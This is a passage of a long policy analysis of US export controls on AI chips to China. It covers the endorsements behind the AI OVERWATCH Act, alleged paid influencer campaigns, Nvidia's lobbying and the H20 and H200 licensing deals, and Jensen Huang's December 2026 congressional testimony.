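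Lutnick may have been the wrong audience for a technical case. He had already said that the H20 sales were part of negotiations with Beijing over rare earth minerals, so the chip's performance was only one of his considerations. The letter was probably more useful to members of Congress, because any Democrat who attacked the decision could point out that Trump's former deputy national security adviser agreed.

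### Who endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. The bill would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before licensing advanced AI chips for China and several other adversaries. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution, a procedure that has applied to arms sales since 1976. Commerce would also have to certify that the sale wouldn't leave American customers short of chips.

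The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) lists three outside supporters. A month later, the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) lists five. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* mentions Microsoft as another supporter.

| Endorser | Type | Reason given in the committee's announcements |
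|---|---|---|
| FDD Action | Security | Congress could check that sales protect national security |
| American Compass | Security, with an economic emphasis | Selling the chips gives up a lasting advantage for short-term profit |
| American Security Fund | Probably security | None |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Closest to safety | AI chips are strategic technologies, "not ordinary exports" |
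| Exiger | Company | None |
| Microsoft | Company | Not on the committee's lists |

The committee called the bill's supporters "industry groups", although only one of those listed is a business. FDD Action is the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank. Americans for Responsible Innovation also campaigns for AI safety rules, but Carson's statement supporting this bill was about militaries. The published statements contain no safety argument.

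Microsoft buys AI chips in large numbers, so it stands to gain from a rule that protects supply for American customers. It may also have had other reasons.

American Compass's endorsement was probably the most useful one for Republicans. They had to consider whether Trump, who had just approved the H200, would see the bill as an attack on him. If he did, they could quote Cass, who called the bill "how America First policy looks".

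FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) endorses the bill and supplies arguments for it. FDD Action published it on 21 January, the day the committee approved the bill. It quotes what Pottinger had told the same committee a week earlier and cites Chris McGuire's estimate that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

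Both are less independent than they appear. Pottinger chairs the foundation's China programme, so FDD Action was quoting a colleague. McGuire's estimate depends on a figure of three million chips, more than three times as many as the United States had approved by May 2026.

The bill had 15 cosponsors when the committee approved it, compared with 33 for a typical bill in the 2019 study, although it was only a month old. The endorsements probably had little to do with its approval. Mast chaired the committee, and in the study a committee chair's bill had about two and a half times the usual odds of getting through committee.

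Jim Banks introduced a Senate version on 30 April 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and FDD Action (2026) endorsed it the same day. The Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) quotes five of the six senators and no outside groups. With three senators from each party on the bill, its supporters had less need of outside endorsements. In July Banks got the bill into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill.

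### Were commentators paid to attack the bill?

On 15 January 2026, six days before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative accounts on X began attacking Mast's bill in very similar words. One belonged to Laura Loomer, whose meeting with Trump had preceded Feith's firing. Several posts described the bill as a Democratic plot, though every cosponsor was a Republican.

Some wrote incorrectly that it would let Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, veto chip sales. A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, so Trump could have protected almost any sale he cared about.

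Model Republic, a publication of the watchdog group the Midas Project, compared the posts. Two accounts used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two had the same rare typo, a lower-case L in place of the capital I in "AI", which would make sense if both people copied the same text. Six of the accounts also appeared to have taken part in earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a company that pays conservative influencers.

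That is good evidence that some of the posters worked from a shared script, but it does not show that anyone paid them. Model Republic acknowledged that an ideological circle might simply have passed around talking points. Nvidia and Influenceable did not reply to its questions. A report by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, credits Model Republic with the finding, so it adds little independent confirmation.

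Supporters of the bill also reused text. FDD Action used the same sentence about "cutting-edge chips" in December and January, and again in April for the Senate version. This raises little suspicion because FDD Action signed it. The complaint against the influencers is stronger if they hid who wrote their words, and stronger still if they hid a payment.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, concludes that more than 80 influencers were "likely" paid over more than a year to promote articles, including defences of chip sales to China. The marketing company Urban Legend apparently organised the campaigns. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers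 pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, reported the payments as allegations.

The clearest examples of paid posts come from Wired's reporting, which Tech Oversight (2026) reproduces. Two parenting influencers promoted American AI for Build American AI, in posts that weren't about chips. They labelled the posts as advertisements but didn't name the sponsor.

Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes a separate operation that used invented people instead of real influencers. It traces thousands of posts to an Israeli influence business that claims to have closed. At the committee's January meeting, Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, had already spoken of influencers acting "at the behest of" foreign governments, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

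The committee approved the bill despite the January posts. Sacks, of the White House, replied "Correct" to one of them, though he may have been agreeing only with its point about the president's authority.

### Witnesses before Congress

Testimony puts an argument on the official record and lets members question the witness. But committee leaders choose the witnesses, and the majority party usually picks most of them. Pottinger testified a week before the vote on Mast's bill, at a hearing Mast had titled "Winning the AI Arms Race against the Chinese Communist Party", so his appearance was closer to an endorsement than to neutral advice.

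Feith's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 is a good example of how a witness can make legislators' work easier. Feith urged the senators to pass six bills and matched each to a problem:

| Bill | Problem it would address, according to Feith |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Chips sold directly to China |
| Chip Security Act | Smuggling and diversion |
| Remote Access Security Act | Chinese companies renting chips abroad |
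| MATCH Act | Chipmaking equipment from Japan and the Netherlands |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Chinese developers training models on the outputs of American ones |
| Chip EQUIP Act | Chinese equipment in subsidised American chip factories |

He also answered the usual objections so that senators could repeat his answers. He responded to the claim that controls push China to make its own chips by saying that China had come to dominate solar panels and batteries without comparable controls. This comparison doesn't show whether the chip controls made China try harder to make them.

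His production figures are a better answer. He cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. If the estimate is even roughly right, Chinese chipmaking was still far behind after more than three years of controls.

Feith told the senators that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of about 660,000. The range is wide, as it was in Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024, so quoting only the median would mislead people.

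Company staff also testify. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June 2025, and Tarun Chhabra testified in December. When a hearing notice lists the witness's employer, members can at least see the company's interest in chip controls.

Disclosure rules reveal less about think tanks' funding. The House requires private witnesses to report federal grants and contracts, and money from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing's subject. They must also disclose any position of trust, such as a directorship, in an organisation with an interest in that subject. They don't have to report their employer's other funders, so a fellow at a think tank funded by corporations or foundations can comply without mentioning that money. The Senate has no equivalent rule covering all its committees.

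### Comments on regulations

Federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Congress exempted export controls from this requirement, so BIS can put a rule into force before asking for comments, as it did with the remote-access rule in November 2026. Matheny's 2019 comment was better timed because it arrived before any draft existed.

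Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the evidence people cite in such comments. They searched federal notices for AI-related terms and chose 40 dockets (the public files for proposed rules or requests for information) from ten agencies. They kept only dockets that had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. They removed short comments, near-duplicates and files without usable text, which reduced the set from 13,698 comments to 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against documents they had labelled by hand.

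| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 times |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times |
| Individuals | 0.62 times |

A business comment of typical length had about four citations. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, so companies may be leaving the legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

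More than half of the organisations that commented cited their own work at least once, but 38 commenters, 5% of the total, made 55% of the self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so self-citation is concentrated in particular organisations more than in industry. Tran and colleagues report a self-citation rate for research articles of 40% for universities and 16% for businesses, although they write at one point that businesses most often refer to their own research.

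These results measure how much evidence commenters supplied, not how much influence they had. Tran and colleagues point out that they don't know how regulators used the citations, and that many of the dockets never led to a regulation. A business can cite little and still get its way, perhaps because it has met the officials in person or because the agency already relies on its technical knowledge. Earlier research they review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. In another study they review, covering 854 rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies sometimes cite a comment mainly to show a court that they considered it.

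It's also unclear how far the findings apply to chips. Tran and colleagues don't name their 40 dockets, so a reader can't tell whether any came from BIS. Their search would probably have found the AI diffusion rule, which has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. But BIS dropped that rule, so the docket may not have met the requirement for a government response. Anyone who repeats the count on comments about the remote-access rule could also check whether BIS changes the rule in response to them.

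## Lobbying, access to the president and campaign money

Because BIS can issue an export rule before taking comments, companies with a stake in chip controls do their more important work in private.

### The toolmakers and Nvidia

After October 2022, the American chip equipment makers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research flooded Congress and federal agencies with letters arguing that the restrictions helped their foreign rivals. They accepted that some controls would exist but tried to keep them narrow. A person familiar with the talks, quoted in The Wire China, said the companies had cooperated enough to convince many officials that "smart, targeted regulations" were possible. The same person said this had let them keep doing "a ton of business in China" and may have been a mistake.

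Nvidia opposed any limit. "They wanted no line to be drawn," a former senior Commerce official said, adding that the company might have had more say over where the line went if it had taken a different approach. Five people told the magazine that Nvidia's representatives dismissed supporters of controls as dumb or uninformed in private meetings. In March 2025 Samuel Hammond, an economist who later signed the letter against H20 sales, published a report on smuggling that criticised Nvidia. Within an hour, the company asked him for a meeting, where, by his account, it insisted there was no evidence of diversion.

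By 2024 the toolmakers' approach looked better. China's share of Nvidia's revenue had fallen from 21% to 13% in two years, and BIS had banned the A800 and H800. But Nvidia's sales to China nearly tripled over the same period, so the controls limited its growth more than they reduced its existing business.

The toolmakers also had an easier case to make. Officials already worried that strict American rules would hand the business to Dutch and Japanese rivals, and they need help describing the many separate tools that equipment rules cover. But a limit on AI chips uses only one or two numbers, and no foreign company was selling an equivalent chip.

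Nvidia continued to attack export controls. When the Biden administration announced the diffusion rule in January 2025, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called it a "200+ page regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later. By August 2025, the two industries' positions had nearly reversed. Trump agreed that month to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China, while a new rule required Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences before shipping equipment to their Chinese subsidiaries.

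### How the H20 decision went back and forth

In early April 2025 Jensen Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where a seat cost $1 million. Afterwards the White House shelved the curbs the industry expected on the H20, according to Michigan Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (9 April 2025).

Nvidia later told the Securities and Exchange Commission that on 9 April, the day the reprieve was reported, the government had informed it that the H20 would need a licence. The best-known example of Huang's access to Trump is therefore also a case where that access failed to prevent a restriction. Trump may have changed his mind within days, or the officials who told reporters about the reprieve may not have known what the Commerce Department was doing.

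Huang had more success in the summer. He met Trump on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia said the government had promised to grant H20 licences. In August Trump told reporters he had asked for 20% of the revenue and that Huang had talked him down to 15%. AMD accepted the same terms for its China chip, the MI308. Trump described the H20 as "an old chip" and "obsolete". Two analysts told The Wire China that these words closely resembled Nvidia's private talking points.

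BIS normally shares a licence application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which can object and take the dispute to more senior officials. In this case, the president agreed terms with the applicant first, and the agencies then had to decide how to implement them. By late August they hadn't done so, and no rule required the 15% payment. But BIS had begun approving licences, and Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on an earnings call that the company could ship some chips without paying.

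The payment was also legally doubtful. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, pointed to two possible obstacles. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and a separate law forbids BIS to charge fees for considering or issuing export licences.

Another explanation for the reversal is that Trump traded access to the H20 for rare earth minerals. The United States had restricted chip design software in May 2025 after China suspended some exports of rare earths, and lifted the restriction in July after China agreed to resume some sales. Tahra Hoops of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told S&P Global that the United States was "being forced to trade away export controls" because it had no domestic source of these materials. Lutnick had also linked the H20 to rare earths.

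Both explanations could be true. Trump needed to give Beijing something because of the rare earths, and Huang's access probably helps explain why Trump chose this chip and attached a payment to it. An administration official argued, with some justification, that the process still left a licence requirement on a chip Biden had not controlled. Biden's officials maintain that they would eventually have banned it.

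Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, pointed out a diplomatic problem. China had long accused the United States of using export controls for economic leverage, and American officials had consistently denied it, but that denial became much harder to make after August 2025.

### The price of the H200

Nvidia wanted to sell China something better than the H20. At an August 2025 press conference, Trump said he might approve a version of its next-generation chip, the B300, with 30% to 50% less performance. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, calculated that even a version with half the performance would beat the H100 and greatly exceed Biden's limits. Saif Khan said Chinese companies could make up for the lower performance by buying more chips, so unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy."

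Trump chose the H200 instead, and Huang has since described the bargaining under oath. Two House committees questioned him on 1 December 2026 and published the transcript three days later (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). Trump first asked for 50% of the proceeds, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). Huang thought that too high and suggested 15%. "And then when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that," he said.

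This is the best evidence in the record that Huang affected a decision on chips, because he admitted it under oath. But he described negotiating a price, which doesn't show that he persuaded Trump to allow the sale. Trump, by Huang's account, already saw the sale as an "opportunity for the United States", and David Sacks and other advisers also favoured sales.

The administration seems to have found a way around the constitutional ban on export taxes. In January 2026 Trump put a 25% import tariff on chips of the H200's class. Nvidia has these chips made in Taiwan, and BIS required them to pass through the United States for independent testing before going to China. The government could therefore collect the 25% when the chips entered the country.

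Applications then moved quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Licensing at the bureau had been very slow the previous summer. Staff shortages probably explain some of that delay, but the contrast suggests that the bureau could work faster once the president had made a decision.

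The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the department's licence files on 19 November 2026. The department had approved nearly 580,000 H200s, which Nvidia had stopped shipping by then. Those H200s would be about two-thirds of the 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips in the committee's total. The committee said the buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies.

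If Nvidia had delivered all the chips at, say, $25,000 each, the government's 25% share would have been about $3.6 billion. That is small relative to the federal budget, but it means the government loses money whenever it refuses a licence, which was never true of ordinary export licences. Huang said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same share of future Blackwell sales.

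The government's interest could grow. Trump told the New York Post in the first week of December 2026 that he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia itself. Semafor reported that White House officials considered the idea serious, though Trump had not raised it with the company.

### What lobbying records leave out

Nvidia used to spend very little on lobbying for a company of its size. In the first quarter of 2024 it paid two outside firms $80,000 each, and a year later it spent close to $1 million in one quarter, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. In the third quarter of 2025, when Congress was debating limits on its sales, it spent $1.9 million, according to Legis1, which tracks lobbying.

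Those figures cover everything Nvidia lobbied on, including antitrust and energy for data centres. American law requires quarterly reports that name the bills and agencies involved, but companies don't have to divide the money between bills or say which side they took. The totals reported by Nvidia, AMD, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore don't show how much each spent lobbying on chips. In 2024, before most of the chip bills existed, OpenAI reported about $1.76 million in total and Anthropic about $720,000.

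On 1 December 2026, CBS News reported in *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run a lobbying effort worth nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. He did this at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he was a longtime board member. The association represents many chip companies, so the sum shouldn't be read as Nvidia's own spending or added to it.

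Even $10.5 million is tiny compared with what was at stake. Huang told the House committees that the Chinese market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year, or more than $11 million an hour. Companies spend far less on influencing policy than it is worth to them, partly because their influence is limited by how much attention officials give them, and Nvidia already had that attention.

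CBS News also reported, citing unnamed sources, that Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Lutnick. In 2025, Kessler had limited access to Lutnick, his boss, according to three other unnamed people. If both accounts are right, a lawyer for the company that BIS regulates could reach the commerce secretary more easily than the head of BIS could. Because the sources are anonymous and the accounts may cover different months, the comparison is suggestive at best.

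Huang would probably not have to register as a lobbyist for his own conversations with Trump. The threshold is a fifth of working time spent lobbying, and a chief executive can negotiate a billion-dollar licence by telephone in far less time than that.

### Four bills and two defence bills

Because Nvidia had influence with the president, people who wanted tighter controls turned to Congress, where they tried to attach their bills to the annual defence bill.

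| Bill | What it would do | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China and other arms-embargoed countries | Congress left it out of the defence bill passed in December 2025 |
| SAFE Chips Act | Make the Commerce Department refuse, for 30 months, licences for chips more powerful than those already allowed | Not law |
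| Chip Security Act | Require exported chips to have a way of detecting diversion, such as location verification | Under negotiation for the 2027 defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress 30 days to block a sale of advanced chips to China | In the Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill since July 2026 |

In October 2025, the Senate passed a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act. Supporters called the act a "measured, technical, and time-sensitive solution" to shortages in the United States, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). Amazon and Microsoft, both large buyers of chips, backed the act, which would have moved them up the queue for chips.

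Nvidia answered that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, so the bill would solve a problem that didn't exist. If that was true, the bill would have required little more than paperwork from Nvidia, since it could have certified that no American customer was waiting. Nvidia fought it hard anyway. One reasonable explanation is that American buyers wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply, so giving them first claim would have worked much like a ban on sales to China.

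Nvidia also attacked the people behind the bill, portraying the Republican-proposed rules as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers", according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*, a newspaper report from late 2025. The label fits some safety-motivated groups that supported controls, but it hardly fits Jim Banks, the Republican senator who sponsored the bill, or most of the former security officials who wanted chip sales to stop. The report estimated that Nvidia could make up to $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year.

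White House officials urged Congress to leave the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. On 3 December 2025 Huang met Trump and then Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee, and told reporters that the act would harm the United States more than the diffusion rule. The final defence bill did not include the act. House Republican leaders had said that it belonged in another bill.

The White House's opposition would probably have been enough to keep the rule out of the must-pass bill, even without Huang's efforts. Republicans controlled both chambers and had little reason to include a rule their own president didn't want. Nvidia's lobbying may have mattered earlier, in persuading the White House to object.

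The SAFE Chips Act was introduced the same week, and Democratic senator Chris Coons was among its leaders. It would write existing limits into law so the president couldn't relax them in a deal. Parameter, a financial news site, attributes the 30-month limit to how quickly AI hardware changes, since a permanent ceiling would end up banning chips that anyone could buy. Trump approved the H200 within days of the bill's introduction, the kind of decision its supporters wanted to prevent.

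The same contest resumed over the 2027 defence bill. After Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version in July 2026, Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the China chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, a sponsor of the Senate version, pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations.

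The chipmakers were in a weaker position than the year before because Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had agreed to attach three chip-export bills, including the ban on Blackwell sales. The House and Senate still had to agree on a final text.

### Campaign money

The largest campaign groups in the AI debate have mostly fought over domestic regulation, and chips are a side issue for them. Leading the Future, a super PAC that began in August 2025, said it raised $125 million that year. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Federal filings list OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, among the largest donors, at about $25 million, along with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Leading the Future wants one national set of AI rules instead of differing state laws. Its advocacy arm, Build American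 AI, is behind some of the influencer advertisements.

Anthropic funded the opposition, announcing a $20 million gift in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, lead the group. Carson also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which organised the letter against H20 sales.

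Anthropic named export controls on AI chips, among other policies, when it announced the gift, so this money is more clearly connected to chips than Leading the Future's is. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in those controls. Voters who saw an advertisement paid for by Public First would have had trouble learning of that interest, because the group is a nonprofit and, unlike a super PAC, doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic disclosed its gift voluntarily.

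The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, in September 2025. That is a large sum from one AI executive's household, but it is weak evidence that donations shaped policy on chip sales to China. OpenAI buys chips and doesn't sell them, so if anything it would gain from keeping scarce chips in the United States.

Nvidia's known gifts went to Trump's projects rather than congressional races. The company gave $1 million to his 2025 inauguration and pledged $25 million for the ballroom he is building at the White House, according to New York Times reporting cited in *What Trump Did After the Nvidia Warnings* (Barber, 2026). Neither counts as campaign spending. Barber asks whether the pledge and Huang's access to Trump changed how officials assessed the risks, and suggests comparing how they treated other companies that wanted to sell advanced chips to China.

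AMD got the same 15% terms as Nvidia on its equivalent of the H20 chip, and the same review policy in January 2026. This is some evidence against the idea that Nvidia's gifts bought special treatment, though AMD could have benefited from a policy that Trump adopted for Nvidia. Many large companies that needed no chip licence also gave money for the ballroom.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and rented out their computing power. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth and that American officials were investigating whether it was helping Chinese companies get around the controls. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no evidence of diversion.

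In November 2026, news organizations reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for China's Ministry of State Security. According to the reporting that Barber relays, intelligence officials told Trump about the relationship in late 2025, and he chose to take no action. After a second briefing, Trump took Jensen Huang to Beijing. When Jensen Huang's job was in danger, Trump called and urged him to fight for it. Nvidia announced his resignation two days later.

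Huang was back in charge before the end of the month. He told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was away. He also said Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about his return. Those calls show how strongly the White House supported Huang personally, but not that it changed any licensing decision for him.

BIS filed the remote-access rule on 16 November, while Huang was out of the job. The rule covers the kind of business that investigators suspected Megaspeed of running. The scandal probably made it much harder for anyone in the White House to hold the rule back, though the rule was proposed before it.

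The leading Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. On 1 December four members of the House questioned Huang for more than 11 hours.

Jensen Huang couldn't remember or didn't know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped the sales, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority produced the summary and chose its five points. Before the interview, the White House Counsel's Office emailed Huang's team to urge thoughtful answers on subjects that affected national security. Huang's lawyer told the committees that the office had given no instruction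 to withhold anything.

Huang named Teter as the person responsible for export compliance, according to *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026). The committees questioned Teter for nine and a half hours the next day. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter's answer was, "Well, it really wasn't him." Meeks concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" (*Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say*, 2026). Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said the company's controls had probably suited a maker of video game chips.

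If Meeks is right, Nvidia had a lawyer who spoke to senior officials every day about selling chips, but nobody clearly in charge of keeping those chips from the wrong people. That would be bad management, not a crime, and the account comes from politicians describing a private interview.

Teter's most serious answer concerned his own lobbying. The New York Times had reported in November that he contacted the Commerce Department agents who were investigating Megaspeed. Asked whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He also believed that Huang had withheld information from him. Teter voiced only a suspicion about Huang's motive, and he had reason to distance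 himself from the matter.

Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, exactly a year after his private meeting with its Republican members. He admitted that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics" (quoted in de Guzman, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Senators in Televised Hearing*).

Huang's biggest concession was about smuggling. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but at the hearing he told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chops in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). People who want location verification had been arguing for years with Nvidia, which denied that smuggling was happening.

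| Claim | What supports it | Answer from Nvidia, Huang or others |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers bring computers with Nvidia chips into China | Huang's sworn testimony | It happens further down the supply chain, after Nvidia has sold the chips to computer makers |
| Huang had a relationship with Alice Huang and didn't tell the board | Huang's sworn testimony | The board had not asked him directly until recently |
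| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | Suspicion by US officials, reported in the press | Huang did not believe it, and Beijing denies it |
| Huang gave her confidential information | No public evidence | Huang denies it |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | A federal investigation that has not publicly established it | Huang believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them |
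| Nvidia broke export law | Suspicion among members of Congress | Nvidia says it complied, and a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company |

The Justice Department's statement helps Nvidia, though it comes from an administration whose president had just urged Huang to keep his job. The department has also subpoenaed Nvidia in its smuggling investigations, as a witness rather than a suspect.

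Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, raised a different problem. He told Huang that spies try to influence people as well as gather information, and that Huang had been seeing Alice Huang while he was lobbying Congress, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). It is hard to test whether Huang's lobbying was influenced in this way, because he already had reason to lobby. Nvidia had opposed limits on its sales since 2022 and had tens of billions of dollars at stake in the Chinese market.

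Huang told the senators that Nvidia had created new compliance and national security posts and was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent news reports. Nvidia had also developed Fleet Intelligence, a technology that helps detect where its chips are, though Huang cautioned that not every customer or country would accept it. If Nvidia can already locate chips, chipmakers will find it hard to argue that the Chip Security Act requires something impossible. The remaining dispute is whether the law should make locating chips compulsory.

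Huang still wanted to sell to China, and told Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, that American companies should be free to sell older generations of chips abroad when the government permits it. She called that "totally unacceptable". Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, said he didn't believe a word Huang said and wanted subpoenas for Nvidia's board. Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut".

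Several Republican senators attacked Huang and were willing to move against his company while Trump was still defending him, although their criticism was less politically risky than a vote against Trump would be. A year earlier, Trump's opposition had been enough to keep the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. A White House spokesperson told Mollman and Feldman that the administration had been "very consistent" in keeping the most advanced chips for American companies. That is true of Blackwell chips but not of the H20, on which policy changed twice in 2025.

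Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Meeks is in line to lead the Foreign Affairs Committee. He has said he wants documents from Nvidia and testimony from its board and senior officials. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

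## How the case for chip controls was framed

At the December 2026 hearing, the senators asked about chips reaching China, while Jensen Huang talked about American companies' freedom to sell. Because they were partly addressing different questions, both sides could be right about the facts and still reach opposite conclusions.

A frame is a way of describing an issue that defines the problem and the remedy that fits it. For example, officials could agree on every fact in an application to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to a Chinese internet company and still disagree about the problem it poses. An official who worries about China's army will ask whether the company works for it. One who worries about America's lead in AI will hardly care who the buyer is, and will ask how much computing power China gains. One who expects foreign customers to turn to Huawei may see refusing the sale as the danger.

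### Sullivan's two speeches

On 16 September 2022, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan spoke to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt set up after the National Security Commission on AI closed. A few weeks earlier, officials had privately told Nvidia that it needed licences for its best chips. Sullivan said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", staying a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

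Under a sliding scale, a chip becomes exportable once American companies have moved far enough past it, so the controls loosen automatically over time. Under Sullivan's aim, a chip stays restricted for as long as it helps China catch up, however old it is. He also thought controls could do more than prevent harm. He said sanctions had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips in military equipment, and that similar measures could hurt other adversaries.

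Biden had approved the China controls months earlier, so the speech explained a decision and didn't prompt one.

Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave narrower reasons for the rule itself. The rule's background section listed China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. Its examples included faster battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons, the design of nuclear and hypersonic missiles, and surveillance of citizens. BIS noted that China meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it didn't present an American lead as a goal in itself. It also didn't mention accidents or loss of control.

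BIS justified controls that went beyond buyers with military ties by pointing to military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. When it explained why Americans needed licences to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, it wrote that this policy made it hard to tell which products were for forbidden uses. The same reasoning leads to refusing AI chips to everyone in China, which Sullivan's aim also requires, so an official could support the rule for either reason.

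Five days after the rule came out, Sullivan (2022) called the restrictions "carefully tailored" in a second speech titled *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, this time to an audience brought together by Georgetown University and CNAS. He said that think tanks and universities had cited the idea of a "small yard, high fence" for years, and added, "We are now implementing it."

Kilcrease, in *Emily Kilcrease, senior fellow at CNAS, speaks to USSC's Economic Security*, traces the phrase "small yard, high fence" to the older policy of staying one or two generations ahead of China while allowing most commercial trade, which was roughly the approach Sullivan had rejected in September. In October he applied this reassuring phrase to a much more ambitious policy, and Biden's officials kept using it. By the end of 2024, according to CNAS's *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024),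 those officials had significantly expanded the restrictions that the phrase was supposed to describe.

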